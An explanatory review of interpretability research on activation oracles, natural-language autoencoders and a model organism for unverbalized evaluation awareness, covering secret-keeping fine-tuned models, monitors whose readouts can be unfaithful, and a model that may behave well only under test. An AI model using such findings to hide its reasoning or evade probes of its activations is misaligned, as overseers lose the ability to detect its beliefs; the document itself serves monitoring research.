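An *activation oracle*, which answers questions about a model's activations, is a fine-tuned copy of that same model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models. To use one, a researcher runs the model under study on some text and records its activations at one layer. The oracle then gets a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation **h** at each question mark changes to

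**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| **v** / |**v**|,

where **v** is the recorded activation. If **h** is (3, 4), with length 5, and **v** is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). It would be the same if **v** were (0, 2), so the oracle gets the direction of an activation but not its length. From there, the oracle writes its answer like any other language model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions, such as whether the model had been told to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. All the training activations come from the original model, so the oracles were never trained to read secrets out of a fine-tuned copy.

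### A secret that never appears in the text

The secret word task uses 20 fine-tuned copies of a model. Each copy gives users hints about one word, such as "moon", but never writes it, and the prompts don't contain it either. The oracle receives activations from a copy and has to name the word, so a program can mark its answers without a judge.

On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The lead was smaller, 59% to 52%, when the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt. On two of three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best method that only queries the model. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the secret word models, which should weaken the traces that narrow training leaves in activations.

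Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, repeated the task with four oracles and asked whether an oracle's confidence indicates when it is right. They tested five confidence methods on each oracle, using 6,000 samples per method (20 words × 100 prompts for the secret-keeping model × three questions for the oracle). Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so the null baseline is an accuracy of at most one in 20.

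The table shows accuracy and, for three of the methods, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). "Agreement" is the share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, choosing from the 20 words | AUROC, choosing from the 20 words | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
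| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Of the other two methods, one uses the probability of the answer's tokens and the other uses the probabilities of five fixed labels from "very low" to "very high". Their AUROCs ranged from about 0.64 to 0.90.

The oracle can get more from an activation than its free answers show. Almost every wrong free answer names none of the 20 words and gives something generic such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues compared the probabilities of the 20 words on those same samples, the right word came first in a third to a half of them. But this only helps an auditor who can list the possible secrets beforehand.

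The oracle's stated confidence is useless. On Qwen3-8B, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.58, while accuracy was 0.41. Calibration error and accuracy add up to almost exactly 1 for all four oracles, as they would if each oracle nearly always claimed to be about 100% sure.

Torrielli and colleagues also used the known answers to choose which layer to take activations from. On Qwen3.6-27B, activations from halfway through the model gave 6% accuracy, and activations from three quarters of the way through gave 41%. The researchers chose the best layer for three of the four oracles by comparing accuracies in this way, which someone auditing a model with an unknown secret could not do.

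### Oracles that stop reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle reads a secret-keeping model worse when it is trained on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained oracles on activations from these copies, using the standard questions.

The effect was clearest on copies that give hints and were fine-tuned without ordinary chat. An oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. On a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite.

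Information about the word seems to reach the oracle but is lost before it answers. A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's activations at layer 33, well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the right word rose again. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it influenced every training activation but was hardly ever the right answer. The probe result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a probe can succeed by recognising which fine-tuned copy the activations came from. The differences between oracles were also smaller on copies trained to refuse to discuss their secret.

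Bersia and Gaintseva's 94% is far above the 41% that Torrielli and colleagues measured on the same base model. The two studies used different words and different fine-tuned copies of that model, and they took activations from different parts of the conversation. Torrielli and colleagues used the end of the user's message, before the model had replied. Bersia and Gaintseva used the reply, which in one of their five settings is a hint. An oracle that can work out what the hint said can guess the word from it, as a human player would.

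### Rebuilding the text instead of reading the state

This shortcut is known as *text inversion*. An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding words, and oracles learn to recover them during training. Suppose a researcher takes an activation from the end of a film review and asks the oracle whether the model considers the film good. The oracle could recover "two hours I will never get back" and answer from that, without reading any judgement the model had made. The answer would be correct even though it required only the text of the review. The same problem affects hidden behaviours, where *Pando* calls it the elicitation confounder.

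The secret word task avoids text inversion if the text contains no clues. In Torrielli and colleagues' version, recovering the text can only produce a wrong answer, and some of the oracles' errors are words copied from the prompt. Bersia and Gaintseva included a setting in which the model writes controlled or uninformative text. Recovery of the secret word stayed high in that setting for the models that give hints, so text inversion does not explain all of their result.

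Karvonen and colleagues used another test, adapted from earlier work. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, with details such as each person's favourite food and sport, and then gave the model only "My name is Maria Silva". This text doesn't contain her favourite food, which the model learned in fine-tuning, so an oracle can't find the answer by recovering the text. On open questions, the trained oracles were about 14% accurate for the open models, where an untrained oracle scored about 5%, and 35% accurate for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. This gap doesn't measure how much the oracle missed, because a fact that the model can produce when asked may not be in the activations of a prompt that only mentions the name.

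*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces AObench, a benchmark designed with text inversion in mind. Its 11 tasks include identifying the secret word, identifying a number in a calculation, predicting whether the model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, and predicting which answer it would give if interrupted. Others measure whether the oracle's descriptions are vague or invented. The task aimed most directly at text inversion gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different passages, and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that only reads the words at those positions would fail, but one that recovers the earlier passage could pass, because the activations also carry information about that passage.

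Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. They had a language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text. This change alone raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where chance is 0. Taking activations from five layers, training on the model's own writing and doubling the strength of the added activation raised it to 0.435.

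The oracle's results also depend on how it is scored and how many activations it receives. When asked whether a reply was sycophantic, the original oracle nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 0.50. But ranking replies by the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so a badly placed threshold largely explains an earlier report of chance performance. On abandoned lines of reasoning, judges gave the original oracle 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last activation and 2.10 when it had the last 50. With 50, it did better than the same language model reading the full text.

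The most direct control is to train a model on the same questions with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text-trained model performed about as well as the oracle, though they do not treat this as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information, but they would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

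### Descriptions that must be turned back into activations

A *natural-language autoencoder* learns from activations alone, apart from a warm-up on explanations written by another language model. It consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* V takes an activation **h** and writes a short text z. The *reconstructor* R sees only the text and produces a vector. The two train together to reduce

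1 − cos(R(z), **h**),

so the text has to contain enough for R to recover the direction of the activation. The setup resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English sentences in place of the latents. Researchers usually score it in the same way, by how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction explains.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that this score cannot show whether the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "copyright" wherever it now writes "trademark", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading. Every reconstruction would be exactly as before, but a person who read the text would come away with false beliefs. In general, for any reversible relabelling σ of texts,

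(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

Real autoencoders need not drift this far, but in practice good reconstruction has not guaranteed plausible explanations. Denamganaï cites an autoencoder whose training started from implausible explanations. It explained 68% of the variance, close to the 70% for a standard autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

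Denamganaï deals with text inversion by separating two kinds of truth. When the conversation settles a question, an activation can tell a monitor nothing that the conversation does not. If Y is whether a statement about the conversation is true, then

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; **h**) ≤ I(Y; conversation),

where I is the information that one thing gives about another. For such questions, a monitor with the conversation marks the upper limit, and the test shows how much survives in the description. Only questions about the model's own processing can show whether a description adds anything.

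For the first kind, Denamganaï took 96 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote true statements about each conversation, then altered one or two claims in each to make up to eight false rivals. For example, a user who asked about trademark compliance would now be asking about copyright compliance. A monitor reads the autoencoder's description and ranks the true statement against its rivals. Its score A is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true statement. Rivals can give themselves away by their wording, so the null baseline F is the score of the same monitor with a description from a different conversation. The reported gain is

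(A − F) / (1 − F).

A language model judging Qwen's descriptions had F = 0.56 and A = 0.615, a gain of about 12%. For Gemma's descriptions, the gain was about 25%. The same judge gained 92–100% when it read the conversation instead. The descriptions did convey the general subject. When the competing options were true statements about other conversations, monitors given the descriptions or the activations gained 58–74% for Qwen.

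Other ways of putting activations into words did no better. An activation oracle's answers gave a 19% gain on Gemma, and the logit lens gave at most 7% on either model. The oracle was at a disadvantage because its only prompt was "Describe this text." and the activations came from a layer it was not trained on. All these descriptions also came from a single activation near the end of the conversation.

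For the second kind of truth, Denamganaï put a hint into multiple-choice questions, then ran the model again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe trained with labels could detect this from the activation, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Monitors recovered little of this information from those descriptions, or from the output of the oracle or the logit lens.

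### A marker for the belief of being tested

A belief about the current conversation is harder to study than a secret word, because the word is the same in every conversation, while the belief's presence varies from prompt to prompt. A model's belief that it is being tested matters for safety, since a model might behave well only during tests. Developers usually look for this belief in the model's written reasoning. But when mentions of testing become rarer, the model may either have stopped noticing tests or have stopped writing about them.

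*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it judges that it is being tested. The researchers first trained the model on 164,470 invented documents about a company, Guild AI, whose X100 models have this habit. The model picked up the habit but also wrote at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers then had another language model cut such passages from the Qwen model's reasoning, and trained the Qwen model to prefer the edited versions. Afterwards, 3.4% of its reasoning traces mentioned that a prompt looked like a test question, compared with 10.1% for the original model, and 0.3% mentioned that the user meant to test it, compared with 8.8%.

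The researchers recorded activations at 11 points before the marker appears and scored three families of methods, all built on the original model:

- Ten linear probes. Four are the difference between average activations on pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six come from passages in which the original model wrote that it might be facing a test.
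- Twenty-two readouts from the Jacobian lens. This works like the logit lens, but first applies a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. The scores compare words such as "benchmark" with words such as "customer".
- An activation oracle that has to answer whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment.

The table gives the median AUROC over four sets of prompts: BBH (reasoning puzzles), WildChat (real conversations with users), and EvalAwareBench and Triggers (both with prompts that contain hints of a test). The probe shown is the best of the ten just before the reasoning starts. The baseline is the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions. The lens and oracle columns are medians calculated from the separate results, and their last entries leave out BBH.

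| Where the activation comes from | Probe | Baseline for probes | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the user's message | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last ten tokens of the message | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Last token of the message | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Just before the reasoning | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
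| 25% through the reasoning | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 50% through | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 75% through | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 4 tokens into the answer | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 16 tokens into the answer | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The probe beats its baseline only at the end of the reasoning. Across all ten probes and 11 points, eight of the 110 medians exceed the baseline, and five or six would be expected to if the probes were no better than neutral directions. The lens and oracle scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the readout with the best median on these same prompts. With its training switched off and its best readout picked the same way, the oracle reached 0.58 just before the reasoning, so the training added only about 0.05.

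The medians hide large differences between sets of prompts. These are the scores just before the reasoning:

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The BBH scores mean little because every BBH prompt starts with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.97. Without BBH, the median falls from 0.66 to 0.53 for the probe, from 0.63 to 0.56 for the oracle and from 0.72 to 0.66 for the lens. The two good scores on WildChat are more interesting, but all three families use activations, so the comparison doesn't show how well one could predict the marker from the prompts alone.

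### Whether the marker reveals a belief

A low AUROC counts against a method only if the marker follows a belief that the methods could have found. The training gives some reason to doubt that it does. The researchers kept only the test prompts on which the model had produced the marker and the WildChat prompts on which it had not. They also trained the model to prefer answers with the marker on the test prompts and answers without it on the WildChat prompts. The labels began as the model's own decisions, but after this selection they matched the source of each prompt exactly. A model could have satisfied this training by learning to recognize benchmark questions, without any belief about being tested.

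The researchers offer several checks. In one, they tell the model in its instructions whether it is being tested. In another, they add to its activations a direction taken from the pairs of prompts about users and evaluators. The table shows the percentage of answers with the marker. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HarmBench of harmful requests.

| Prompts | No statement | Told it is being tested | Told it is not | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
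|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| BBH | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 70.8 | 0.3 | 56.4 | 0.2 |
| Triggers | 4.8 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

A model that only recognised exam questions would still mark MMLU after being told that it is not being tested, so the marker must depend on more than format. The rise after the opposite statement is weaker evidence, since some of the training examples contained that statement. Neither result shows what the model believes when it isn't told whether it is being tested. The drop to 0.1% on MMLU even suggests that the marker depends more on what the model is told than a belief would, because a model that recognises an exam question has reason to doubt a claim that it is not being tested.

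A second check compares the marker with what the original model wrote about the same prompts. The organism produced the marker 72% of the time when the original had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, and 17% of the time otherwise. The link may come mostly from differences between sets of prompts. On MMLU, for instance, the marker appears almost every time, while the original model mentioned a test on only 35% of the questions. These data can't show whether the other 65% are cases of silent recognition, which the organism is meant to expose, or whether training made the marker too common.

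The marker appears on 11% of prompts with remarks that the user intends to test the model and on 24% of the others, a slightly negative link. Such remarks were most frequent on harmful requests, where the marker is rare. At best, then, the marker shows that the model has noticed a test question. It is weak evidence of whether the model suspects the user's motives, a suspicion more likely to change how a model responds to a harmful request.

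The researchers also sampled answers to the same prompts eight times and found that the marker rate hardly changed, which is why they use one sample per prompt as the label. The rate can stay stable even if individual labels change, but how much it varies between samples gives some indication of how stable the labels are. If all 200 BBH prompts had the same 63% chance of a marker, the rate would vary by about 3.4 percentage points between samples. It varied by 1.1, so most prompts must get the marker either nearly always or nearly never. On EvalAwareBench, the rate would vary by 2.3 points if all prompts had the same chance, and it varied by 1.9. This implies that a prompt there that gets the marker once would get it again only about 40% of the time, although the estimate is very rough with only eight samples. If the labels are that unstable, no method could score close to 1 on them.

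The methods may also have failed because training moved the belief to a place where a probe fitted on the original model cannot find it. The steering results are some evidence against this. Adding the direction from the original model raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, so the direction still has an effect in the organism. Yet the same direction predicts the marker with a median AUROC of only 0.49 just before the reasoning. This is the reverse of the counting model and Othello-GPT, where probes could read information that the network did not use. However, the researchers tuned the layers and strength to change the marker as much as possible, and steering that strongly may put the model into a state that it rarely enters on ordinary prompts.
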